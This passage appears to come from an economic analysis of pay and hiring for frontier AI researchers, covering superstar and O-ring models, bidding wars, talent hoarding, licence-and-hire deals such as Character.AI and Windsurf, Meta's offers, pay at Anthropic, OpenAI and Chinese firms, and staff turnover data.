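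The formula has a mixed record. It does not fit the United States before 1970, when executive pay was flat for decades, or Japan, where pay did not keep up with the boom in firm values in the 1980s. A later test, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, covered the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009 firm value fell by 17% and executive pay by 28%; in the next two years they rose by 19% and 22%. Pay moved in the predicted direction, but fell by much more than the formula predicted. Pay can also follow company value because of weak oversight. *Superstars and Top Inequality* (Acemoglu, 2015) cites research by Bertrand and Mullainathan showing that executives without effective boards are rewarded more for luck, such as a change in the oil price.

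### One weak link can spoil the product

Rosen's singers mostly succeed or fail alone. Training a frontier model takes a large team, and one person's mistake can waste everyone else's work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of work. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold at launch.

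Suppose that a product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. Kremer defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing it perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, a firm cannot make up for one poor worker by adding another. Ten workers with a q of 0.99 preserve 90% of the product's value, while ten with a q of 0.95 preserve only 60%. Wages in the model follow output, so the better workers are 4% more skilled and earn 51% more. If the product needed 50 tasks instead of ten, they would earn almost eight times as much.

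The multiplication also gives firms a reason to group strong people together. Suppose two workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.6. Pairing each strong worker with a weak one keeps 0.54 of the full value per pair, or 1.08 in total. Pairing the strong workers together and the weak workers together keeps 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. A firm that already has a strong worker therefore gains more from hiring a second than a firm with a weak worker would, and can outbid it. This gives researchers a financial reason to care who else is joining a lab, as Brockman's candidates did in 2015.

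In a version of the model where work is done in stages, the most skilled people do the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more of the work already done. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. The equivalent at an AI lab might be the person who decides when a design is ready for the largest and most expensive training run.

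Much AI research does not work like this. A failed small experiment rarely damages the others, and a lab may need only one success in many attempts. A lab can also assign a second person to a critical task. Kremer notes that when one worker serves as a backup for another, as with two pilots, it is best to pair the strongest with the weakest, which reverses the usual grouping. Someone whose mistake could ruin a training run is not necessarily hard to replace, because the lab may only need a competent person in that job at all times.

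### Two labs bid for the same researcher

A simplified auction shows how these ideas set a price. Two labs want to hire researcher A for a year. Either could instead hire B, who is nearly as good, at an ordinary salary. Lab 1 spends $10 billion a year on compute and Lab 2 spends $4 billion. A would save either lab 1% more of its compute than B would, so A is worth $100 million more than B to Lab 1 and $40 million more to Lab 2. Lab 2 drops out once A's premium over B's salary passes $40 million, and Lab 1 wins by paying slightly more than that. Lab 1 would have paid up to $100 million, so it gains nearly $60 million.

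Now suppose that losing A to Lab 2 would also cost Lab 1 $50 million in business. The most that Lab 1 would pay rises to $150 million, but the price stays just above $40 million unless another bidder pushes it up. If Lab 2 would gain the business that Lab 1 lost, the most it would pay rises to $90 million, and Lab 1 would have to pay a little more than that.

| Situation | Lab 1's limit | Lab 2's limit | Premium A receives |
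|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | $100 million | $40 million | Just over $40 million |
| Losing A would cost Lab 1 $50 million in business | $150 million | $40 million | Just over $40 million |
| Lab 2 would also gain that $50 million | $150 million | $90 million | Just over $90 million |
| Both compute budgets double, with no effect on other business | $200 million | $80 million | Just over $80 million |
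| Original budgets, and another researcher as good as A is available | $100 million | $40 million | Close to zero |

When the budgets double, A's premium doubles too, although A is no better than before and no harder to replace. High pay alone therefore does not prove that a researcher is irreplaceable. Lab 1 pays over $40 million extra for A, yet B could do almost the same job with about 1% more compute. A researcher can also be worth a lot to a lab and still get low pay. If another researcher is as good as A, and each lab needs only one of them, the labs have no reason to bid against each other, even though either researcher would still save Lab 1 $100 million.

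The example treats a dollar of saved compute as worth a dollar, which is only true if the lab can put that compute to good use or spend less. But at least one large employer has made a similar argument. Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory* quotes a July 2025 interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the best "50 or 70" researchers. He wanted the smallest group of people who could hold the whole project in their heads. According to The Information, whose editor interviewed him, he called the pay "quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres.

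A company can still waste money on an expense that is small compared with its budget. If Meta paid 70 people $100 million each, it would spend $7 billion, equal to 3.5% of a $200 billion compute budget. The spending would pay off only if these people made the compute at least 3.5% more useful than cheaper researchers would have.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, made a similar calculation in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). Meta had made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, and he said that someone who could raise such a figure by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. An increase of 0.16% for a single year would cover that payment. But he said it is not obvious whether these researchers earn too much or too little, because nobody knows how much AI will change business. He also doubted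 that AI is like a sports league, where only one team can win the championship. If several labs can prosper at once, losing a researcher to a rival does less harm, and a lab has less reason to pay extra to prevent it.

### Paying to keep someone from a rival

A pre-emptive bid includes such an extra amount, like the $50 million in the example. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) analysed markets in which a sale to one buyer harms others. A buyer will then pay up to the value of its own use of the object plus the harm it avoids by keeping the object from a rival. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) showed that the seller can also collect money from parties who do not get the object. By the same logic, a lab might pay a researcher to stay at a university.

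Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, applied this idea to companies that buy a start-up for its staff. Their model has two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither firm would buy it to remove a competitor. Each firm knows whether the start-up's staff would suit it well or badly, but not how well they would suit its rival. One firm can bid before the other.

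A firm might buy a team that suits it badly to keep the team from a rival. In a made-up example, two rival firms each earn $100 million and a start-up earns $10 million. If the firm that bids first bought the start-up, its earnings would rise to only $108 million, less than the $110 million the two businesses earn separately. After paying $10 million for the start-up, it would have $98 million left. If it didn't buy, there is an even chance that the team would suit the rival well and the rival would buy it, cutting the first bidder's earnings to $90 million. Otherwise they would stay at $100 million. Not buying is therefore worth $95 million on average, so the firm is better off buying, even though the staff would have been more productive at the start-up.

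Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, and they think it could also occur when firms hire people directly. It can do more damage than hoarding a technology, because a firm could license a technology to a rival that has a better use for it. A firm can't license its employees because it doesn't own them, so it can only try to stop them from joining the rival. In the model, hoarding also increases hiring and can increase layoffs when business turns bad.

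Hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger, which was roughly the position of Google and the new OpenAI in 2015. It is less likely when several firms bid at once or when the people being recruited have strong bargaining power. Both conditions held for famous AI researchers, so the model applies better to a promising team that only one lab has noticed. A lab may still make a pre-emptive bid for a famous researcher, but when several labs bid, the researcher is more likely to end up where they are most useful.

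### How the winning bidder can pay too much

In the auction for researcher A, both labs know exactly how much compute A would save, but real employers have to guess. Papers often have many authors, and a person's best results may have depended on a former employer's chips, software and colleagues.

Kremer worked out how employers should estimate a worker's skill from an unreliable test score. The best estimate lies between the score and the average skill of the worker's group, and the less reliable the score, the closer the estimate should be to the average. A lab that cannot tell who did what at a successful rival might therefore offer all of the rival's researchers similar amounts, which would be too much for some and too little for others.

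Splitting the credit for teamwork is hard even with full information. If each of ten people could have ruined a training run, each can truthfully say that the whole result depended on them, and their claims add up to ten times its value. Hiring one of the ten also does not bring over the rest of the team. Amy Anton, a recruiter who used to hire for Google DeepMind, said in a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that a big name can attract other talented people, but that a "trophy case of researchers" still needs to work well together. She added that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, a harm that the auction leaves out.

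Bidding makes errors of judgement more expensive. Suppose that A is worth $100 million to every lab, and that each lab is equally likely to guess $60 million, $100 million or $140 million. The guesses are right on average, but if every lab bids up to its own guess, the lab that most overrates A tends to win and can overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. With two labs, both have to guess $140 million for the price to get that high, which happens 11% of the time. With five labs, at least two have to guess that much, and the chance rises to 54%. A careful lab bids less than its own estimate to allow for this, though a lab afraid of falling behind may find that difficult.

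A researcher's current employer usually knows more about the researcher's ability than outsiders do, so if it declines to match another lab's offer, that lab should consider why. Google had already employed Sutskever for more than two years when it made him an offer, so its offer is better evidence of his ability than an outside company's would have been.

In 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's researchers that Meta had hired a few great people but had to go "quite far down their list", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). If so, Meta may have paid extraordinary prices for its second or third choices. But Altman was trying to keep his own staff, and he may not have known whom Meta wanted most.

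A few generous bidders can raise pay for everyone. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of firms decide to pay their chief executives twice as much as other firms of the same size, pay doubles throughout the market. If 10% decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. Siegler wondered whether Meta, where Zuckerberg has a founder's control, was a "desperate actor" that had reset the market in this way. If all the other firms become willing to pay twice as much, a sensible competitor has to either double its own executive's pay to keep that person or pay about 59% more than before for someone less talented.

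## What labs have paid for researchers and teams since 2023

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, large companies have spent billions of dollars on deals to hire the leaders of start-ups, and have offered individual researchers tens or hundreds of millions. The deal totals are fairly well established, but individual offers are harder to check because most became public through anonymous sources or through executives trying to keep their own staff.

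### Licence-and-hire deals

Google bought DNNresearch and DeepMind outright. Since 2024 large firms have often used a licence-and-hire deal instead, which Quartz calls a "reverse acqui-hire". The buyer pays to license a start-up's technology and separately hires its founders and some of its staff. The start-up uses the money to pay its investors and carries on with its remaining staff. The buyer gets the people it wants within days, without taking over the start-up's products or debts. Regulators have looked into whether such deals also help large companies avoid merger review.

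Microsoft made one of the first such deals in March 2024. It paid $650 million in cash, according to Quartz, for access to the models of Inflection, an OpenAI rival, and hired most of its roughly 70 employees. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection, joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI. Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned from its own chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

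In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current chatbots. Shazeer had quit in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot he had developed. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. According to Fortune (2026), the $2.7 billion covered rehiring both founders and licensing some of the company's technology. In January 2026 Shazeer was co-leading work on Gemini, Google's main AI model.

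Most of the money went to shareholders. Investors received $88 a share, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round, which had valued the company at $1 billion. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. A founder would have profited from any sale at that price, so this money mainly paid him for what he had already built.

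Thirty researchers from Character.AI's staff of about 130 followed the founders to Google. The company kept its chatbots but stopped building its own models and used free ones such as Meta's Llama instead. Its remaining employees received ownership of the company, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a short summary of a Financial Times report. A year later the company was considering a sale or a new funding round at a valuation above $1 billion, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. If investors had agreed to that valuation, the company without its founders would have been worth at least 40% of the value implied by Google's price. The other $1.5 billion or so is a very rough estimate of what Google paid for the people, since a lot can change at a start-up in a year.

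The Wall Street Journal wrote that people in the industry widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the deal. Futurism quoted Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, as calling Shazeer "clearly a great person in that space" but questioning whether he was "20 times as good as other people". According to the economics of superstar pay, he could earn far more than other researchers without being 20 times as good.

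Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 others. About half the money reportedly went to investors and half into pay for the people Google hired. Some of the roughly 250 employees left behind had expected to profit from the sale to OpenAI and now stood to get nothing. Three days later another coding start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf and gave all these employees a share of the proceeds. Staff who aren't hired in a licence-and-hire deal depend on what the founders and investors leave them, whereas in an ordinary purchase every shareholder sells on the same terms.

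The price per person hired was about $10 million for Inflection, $84 million for Character.AI and $60 million for Windsurf. The Inflection figure was within the range of $8 million to $13 million per employee that Google paid for DeepMind in 2014. The later two were much higher, though both start-ups also had popular products.

### Meta and Scale AI

Meta spent the most. Its Llama 4 model disappointed Mark Zuckerberg in April 2025, and that June the company invested $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for AI developers. Zuckerberg had reportedly been willing to invest $5 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had asked for $20 billion. Wang moved to Meta with a few colleagues to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

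Meta's $14.3 billion paid for a 49% stake in Scale as well as for hiring Wang. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. Investors had valued it at $13.8 billion in 2024, and in spring 2025 it was discussing a share sale at $25 billion. At those earlier valuations, a 49% stake was worth $6.8 billion or $12.3 billion, so Meta paid between $2 billion and $7.5 billion extra. Some of that may reflect growth that Meta expected. Wang was a founder and manager rather than a researcher. Other AI developers had reason to stop sending their data to a company that Meta partly owned. Scale cut about 14% of its staff a month after the deal.

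### Meta's offers to individuals

Zuckerberg wrote to researchers himself that summer and invited some to his homes. One researcher thought the message was a hoax and did not answer for several days. In June, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered people at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

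Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, wrote that the three had not received such bonuses and called the story fake news. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. Bosworth said that only a few senior leaders could get offers of that size, and that the money combined several things rather than being a signing bonus.

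These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Beyer spoke for three people, and Bosworth disputed how common the offers were and what they contained, but not that some came to $100 million. Altman's version made the people who stayed at OpenAI look principled and Meta look desperate. Bosworth was talking to thousands of employees who might wonder why nobody had offered them $100 million. Meta most likely offered a handful of people packages worth about that much over several years. The New York Times reported that offers to staff at OpenAI and Google ranged from $1 million to $100 million.

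In July the newspaper reported a larger offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of a doctorate and co-founded Vercept, a start-up with about ten employees. He turned down Meta's first offer of roughly $125 million over four years. Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to about $250 million, potentially including up to $100 million in the first year, and Deitke accepted. His move is certain, but the amounts come from unnamed sources. If they are right, the first offer was far below the most that Meta would pay, and the final one was 15 times the total Vercept had raised.

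In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported the largest figure, a Meta offer to Andrew Tulloch that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch was a Facebook engineer when OpenAI tried to hire him in 2016. He left for OpenAI in 2023 and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. He refused Meta's offer, then joined the company a few months later for an undisclosed amount, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays the Journal's reporting.

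Tulloch announced his departure in September 2026, less than a year after he had arrived. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had put it off until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. By November, Kabir (2026) was describing the offer Tulloch had refused as his pay, writing in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion had left after a year.

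### What a headline figure contains

A large package usually combines a salary, a signing bonus, and shares that vest over several years. It may also include shares or bonuses that depend on meeting targets. Suppose a company offers a $200 million package over four years: a salary of $1 million a year, a signing bonus of $16 million, $120 million in shares that vest in equal parts each year, and another $60 million in shares if the researcher meets every target. The amount the researcher receives can be very different from $200 million.

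| What happens | Total received |
|---|---|
| The researcher stays four years and meets every target; the share price does not change | $200 million |
| The same, but the share price doubles before any shares vest | $380 million |
| The researcher stays four years but misses the targets, and the share price halves before any shares vest | $80 million |
| The researcher leaves after one year and keeps the bonus; the share price does not change | $47 million |

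A friend of the researcher could truthfully tell a reporter that the offer was worth up to $380 million, even though the employer had promised only $20 million in cash. Tulloch's $1.5 billion was also a best-case figure, which assumed top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. If his eventual contract had an ordinary vesting schedule, he gave up most of its value by leaving so soon.

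Shares in a private company are even harder to value. Their price comes from the latest funding round, and the holder usually has to wait for the company's permission to sell. At Brockman's discount of 20% for each year of waiting, $10 million in shares that a researcher cannot sell for three years is worth about $5.1 million today.

### Bonuses, faster vesting and share sales

Employers responded to Meta by paying people to stay. In August 2025 OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff, The Verge reported. The most sought-after researchers received several million dollars each, and many engineers received hundreds of thousands. OpenAI pays the bonuses in instalments over two years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest.

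Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Google and Meta instead let some recruits' shares vest sooner, sometimes within months. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive because the researcher takes less risk. But it also gives the researcher less reason to stay once the shares have vested, so the company may soon have to bid again to keep them.

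Letting staff sell shares creates a similar problem. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the company applied to list on the stock market, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing would let more of them sell. Employees value shares more if they can sell them, but people who have already become rich are harder to keep, or to hire away, with money. A senior OpenAI researcher who had refused an approach from Zuckerberg told The Information that colleagues who saw a $25 million offer now thought, "Well, after tax it's half that."

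Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that it would be unfair to pay some employees ten times as much as equally skilled colleagues just because Zuckerberg had picked them. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the company's seven co-founders also hold almost equal shares of a combined stake of about $200 billion. Equal pay avoids the resentment that expensive recruits can cause, but a lab can only refuse to match offers if its staff have other reasons to stay, such as rapidly rising shares.

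New labs have fewer ways to keep their researchers. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion by the time Tulloch left, and in January 2026 three more members of its founding team went back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman write that such start-ups cannot give many employees the cash that established companies pay, and that their shares are riskier. If a lab with $2 billion paid 50 researchers $10 million each, it would spend a quarter of its money in a year, before buying any compute. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were leaving because OpenAI was offering "insane packages", and suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising. If so, these were partly pre-emptive bids, but this unnamed person is the only source for either claim.

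### Pay at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic's securities filings are much better evidence than any leak, because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). Kabir calculates that this is $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The total includes salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, but the largest part was $1.07 billion in stock-based pay, a figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026).

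The average covers everyone from researchers to office staff, so it doesn't show what a top researcher earns. It probably understates the cost per person, because the company was growing fast and fewer than 5,300 people worked there for the whole quarter. Employees could also end up gaining a very different amount from their shares. Accountants usually value shares on the day the company grants them and spread that cost over the vesting period, so the expense leaves out any later rise in price.

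Anthropic's staff costs were only 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than twice its revenue in 2023. The company told investors that the density of talent matters more than the amount. Its revenue per employee was about double Meta's.

OpenAI has not published accounts in the same detail. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, nearly double Anthropic's later yearly rate of about $800,000. Google and Meta do not report AI researchers' pay separately from that of other staff, so the only available figures for them come from leaked offers.

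Executives' pay is better documented. Amodei received $18 million in 2025, according to Anthropic's filing (*see* KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*). If the reports about Deitke are right, Meta promised him more than three times as much a year on average. But Amodei's yearly pay is tiny compared with his stake in Anthropic, so anyone deciding between founding a lab and working for one would look mainly at the shares.

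### Pay in China

Chinese companies pay less than American ones, but their offers have risen quickly. Late in 2025 a large technology company offered core engineers at leading AI start-ups triple their salaries, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). To keep them, the start-ups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan a year ($1.5 million at the November 2026 exchange rate). By late 2026 specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, routinely earned at least that much in cash and shares. Recruiters said a senior DeepSeek researcher would no longer consider less than 20 million yuan, about $3 million.

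A few people earn much more. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the Chinese news group 36Kr, describes a steep pyramid:

| Group | Yearly pay in yuan | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A few people in each company's model team | Over 100 million | Over $15 million |
| About 10 to 20 well-known people at each large company | Over 10 million | Over $1.5 million |
| Several dozen top graduates at each company | 5 million or more | $750,000 or more |
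| Ordinary AI researchers | 2 million to 3 million | $300,000 to $450,000 |

Doctoral interns in important areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, or at least $16,000 a month for full-time work. Google's interns earned about $11,000 a month in 2016.

Most of these figures come from recruiters, who usually earn a percentage of a new employee's first-year pay and so gain when candidates expect more. But several employees gave 智能涌现 similar numbers, which makes the lower tiers more believable than the top one. As in the United States, the totals include more than cash. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance for 6 million yuan said the package included share options, bonuses and "Doubao shares", stock available only to staff in its AI businesses.

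ByteDance lost nearly 70 key technical staff from Seed, its model-building unit, in about a year. The company raised its spending on bonuses by 35%, lifted the pay limits for every grade, and offered to buy back Doubao shares at a stated price. An employee told 智能涌现 that Seed also keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas, so that if a rival hired one, the other could take over with little disruption. Keeping two teams is expensive, and the new bonuses suggest that ByteDance does not fully rely on this arrangement.

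An employee of another large company described an openly hostile plan to weaken a competitor. The company had listed the competitor's ten most important people and tried to recruit them all. It encouraged any who refused to found a start-up instead, and offered to help them find investors. If this account is true, the company was willing to help people it would never employ, so what it spent on them is a poor measure of how much they could have done for it.

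### Comparison with 2015

Reporters now often quote pay totals for four years or more, so a fair comparison with the offers of 2015 and 2016 has to use yearly amounts.

| Person or group | Yearly amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch at Facebook, 2016 | $800,000 | Brockman's email |
| Wojciech Zaremba, offer from Facebook, 2015 | About $1.25 million | Brockman's email about a spoken offer |
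| Ilya Sutskever, offer from Google, 2015 | $6 million | His testimony in 2026 |
| Matt Deitke, offer from Meta, 2025 | About $62.5 million on average | Unnamed sources |
| Andrew Tulloch, refused offer from Meta, 2025 | Up to $250 million | Unnamed sources; Meta disputes it |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million | Securities filing |

Zaremba and Deitke are the most comparable pair, since both were in their twenties and neither had a doctorate yet. Deitke's offer was about 50 times as large as Zaremba's, while American consumer prices rose by a little over a third in those ten years. Tulloch's two figures differ by a factor of more than 300, but one is what he earned and the other is the most he might have earned under a contract he refused.

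Newspapers report the largest offers, so more is known about pay at the top of the market than in the middle. Brockman's list was less selective because he was trying to find out what OpenAI had to match. Ian Goodfellow, one of the scientists he most wanted, was earning $765,000 a year at Google. Anthropic now spends two-thirds more than that on its average employee, so pay below the top has also risen a great deal, though by far less than 50 times.

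Meta's capital spending, which now goes largely on data centres and their chips, grew nearly 30-fold, from about $2.5 billion in 2015 to about $72 billion in 2025. By the logic of the two-lab auction, the most Meta could sensibly pay for a better researcher grew by the same factor.

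## Where researchers go and the reasons they give

Employment records cover many more job moves than leaked offers, which concern a few famous people. The records can show whether AI workers gather at a few companies.

### Hiring networks from 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs to track workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It counts a job as an AI job if its title or description contains any of 213 terms. It maps moves separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and compares people leaving AI jobs with people leaving other jobs.

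Preferential attachment, the tendency of companies that have already hired many people to attract the next ones, was stronger for AI workers than for other workers. Li and colleagues modeled a company's chance of making the next hire as proportional to k^α, where k is the number of people it has hired so far, and estimated α from the records. If α is 1, a company that has hired 1,000 people is ten times as likely to make the next hire as one that has hired 100, and its lead stays in proportion. In the American records, α was 1.046 for AI workers and 0.965 for others. The larger company would then be 11.1 times as likely to hire the next AI worker, but only 9.2 times as likely to hire the next worker of another kind, so its proportional lead would slowly grow in AI and shrink elsewhere. Europe was similar. In Southeast Asia, where α was 1.239 for AI workers, the larger company would be 17.3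 times as likely to hire the next one.

The American difference is small, and AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring. Across the three regions, the top tenth of companies by AI hiring made 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. For other workers, the top tenth made about 83% of hires. The leaders in AI also changed more often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how many people they attracted from other popular employers. In the United States, 72.6% of the top tenth in AI were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other workers.

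Preferential attachment would appear if good researchers attract others, but also if some companies had always had more money or better projects. Companies that rose in the ranking were worth slightly more the following year, even after allowing for the size of their workforce. The cause of this is also uncertain, and Li and colleagues accept that good business prospects may attract both workers and investors.

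Walmart and JPMorgan Chase were among the ten highest-ranked American companies, so the records cover a broad AI workforce, and only a tiny part of it designs frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, then private companies, are not in the records.

### Staff turnover at the main labs

The most widely quoted retention figures for the labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It uses the data to help the start-ups it funds hire staff, so it benefits from a reputation for knowing the job market. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these people had joined between 2021 and early 2023, so nearly all of their first two years came before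 Meta's huge offers of summer 2025. Meta's figure probably covers the whole company. SignalFire (2026) left Meta out of a later comparison of AI labs because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately.

Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire thought part of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large staff with many long-serving people.

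The British data company Zeki Data shared more recent figures exclusively with Fortune for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers and interns. Its numbers are far from SignalFire's hiring ratios, which OODA Loop reported, but both firms' figures put the labs in the same order.

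| Company | Engineers hired for each one lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google; for Zeki, DeepMind only | 1.17 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

A fast-growing lab does well on this measure even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. Zeki puts yearly growth since 2022 at 27% for DeepMind and 152% for Anthropic. If each lab started a year with 1,000 researchers and lost 100 of them, DeepMind would have to hire 370 people to grow at its rate, or 3.7 for each one it lost. Anthropic would have to hire 1,620, or about 16 for each one it lost.

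However, growth does not seem to explain all of Anthropic's lead. Its growth rate and hiring ratio imply that it loses about 7 people a year for every 100 it had at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 21 for OpenAI, which has grown by about 97% a year. Both results are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone.

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one it lost. That ratio later fell, though DeepMind was still gaining more people than it lost. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind also had far more competitors by then. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but in 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them, partly because Anthropic and the French lab Mistral were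 recruiting there too.

### ByteDance's losses and DeepSeek's home-trained staff

Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's Seed unit within a year, and almost 30 of them joined the same large Chinese company to work on computing systems and data, according to Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). A group that size from one team can bring much of its tacit knowledge, including things no single member knows. A recruiter with nearly ten years in the field told Tech星球 that ByteDance's losses looked worse than they were because its AI staff is so large. He thought Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had more stable teams.

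DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. The backgrounds of the start-up's staff are evidence of how scarce the skill to build such a model is. If only people trained at leading American labs and universities had that skill, DeepSeek should have employed many of them.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201, of whom 111 (55%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever held an American affiliation, and for 31 of them it had lasted just one year. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. The share with wholly Chinese careers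 had hardly changed, at 53.5% of those with known affiliations.

Zegart and Johnston also compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's safety report for its o1 model. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median OpenAI author 338. The averages were much further apart, at just over 1,000 for DeepSeek and 4,403 for OpenAI, because OpenAI had a few extremely well-known scientists. DeepSeek built a competitive model without many such scientists.

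The data have some obvious flaws. Zegart and Johnston matched authors by name in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and different Chinese names often look the same in Latin letters. The data place one supposed DeepSeek author at Boston Children's Hospital, apparently by mistake. The author lists also include people who labelled data or handled legal compliance. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had careers entirely in China, so the core team may rely more on foreign experience than the totals suggest.

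DeepSeek's record is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only veterans of a few Western labs can do this work. But it does not show that any good graduate could, because DeepSeek's researchers had solid publication records and could read what others had published. A result is also easier to reach once somebody else has shown it is possible.

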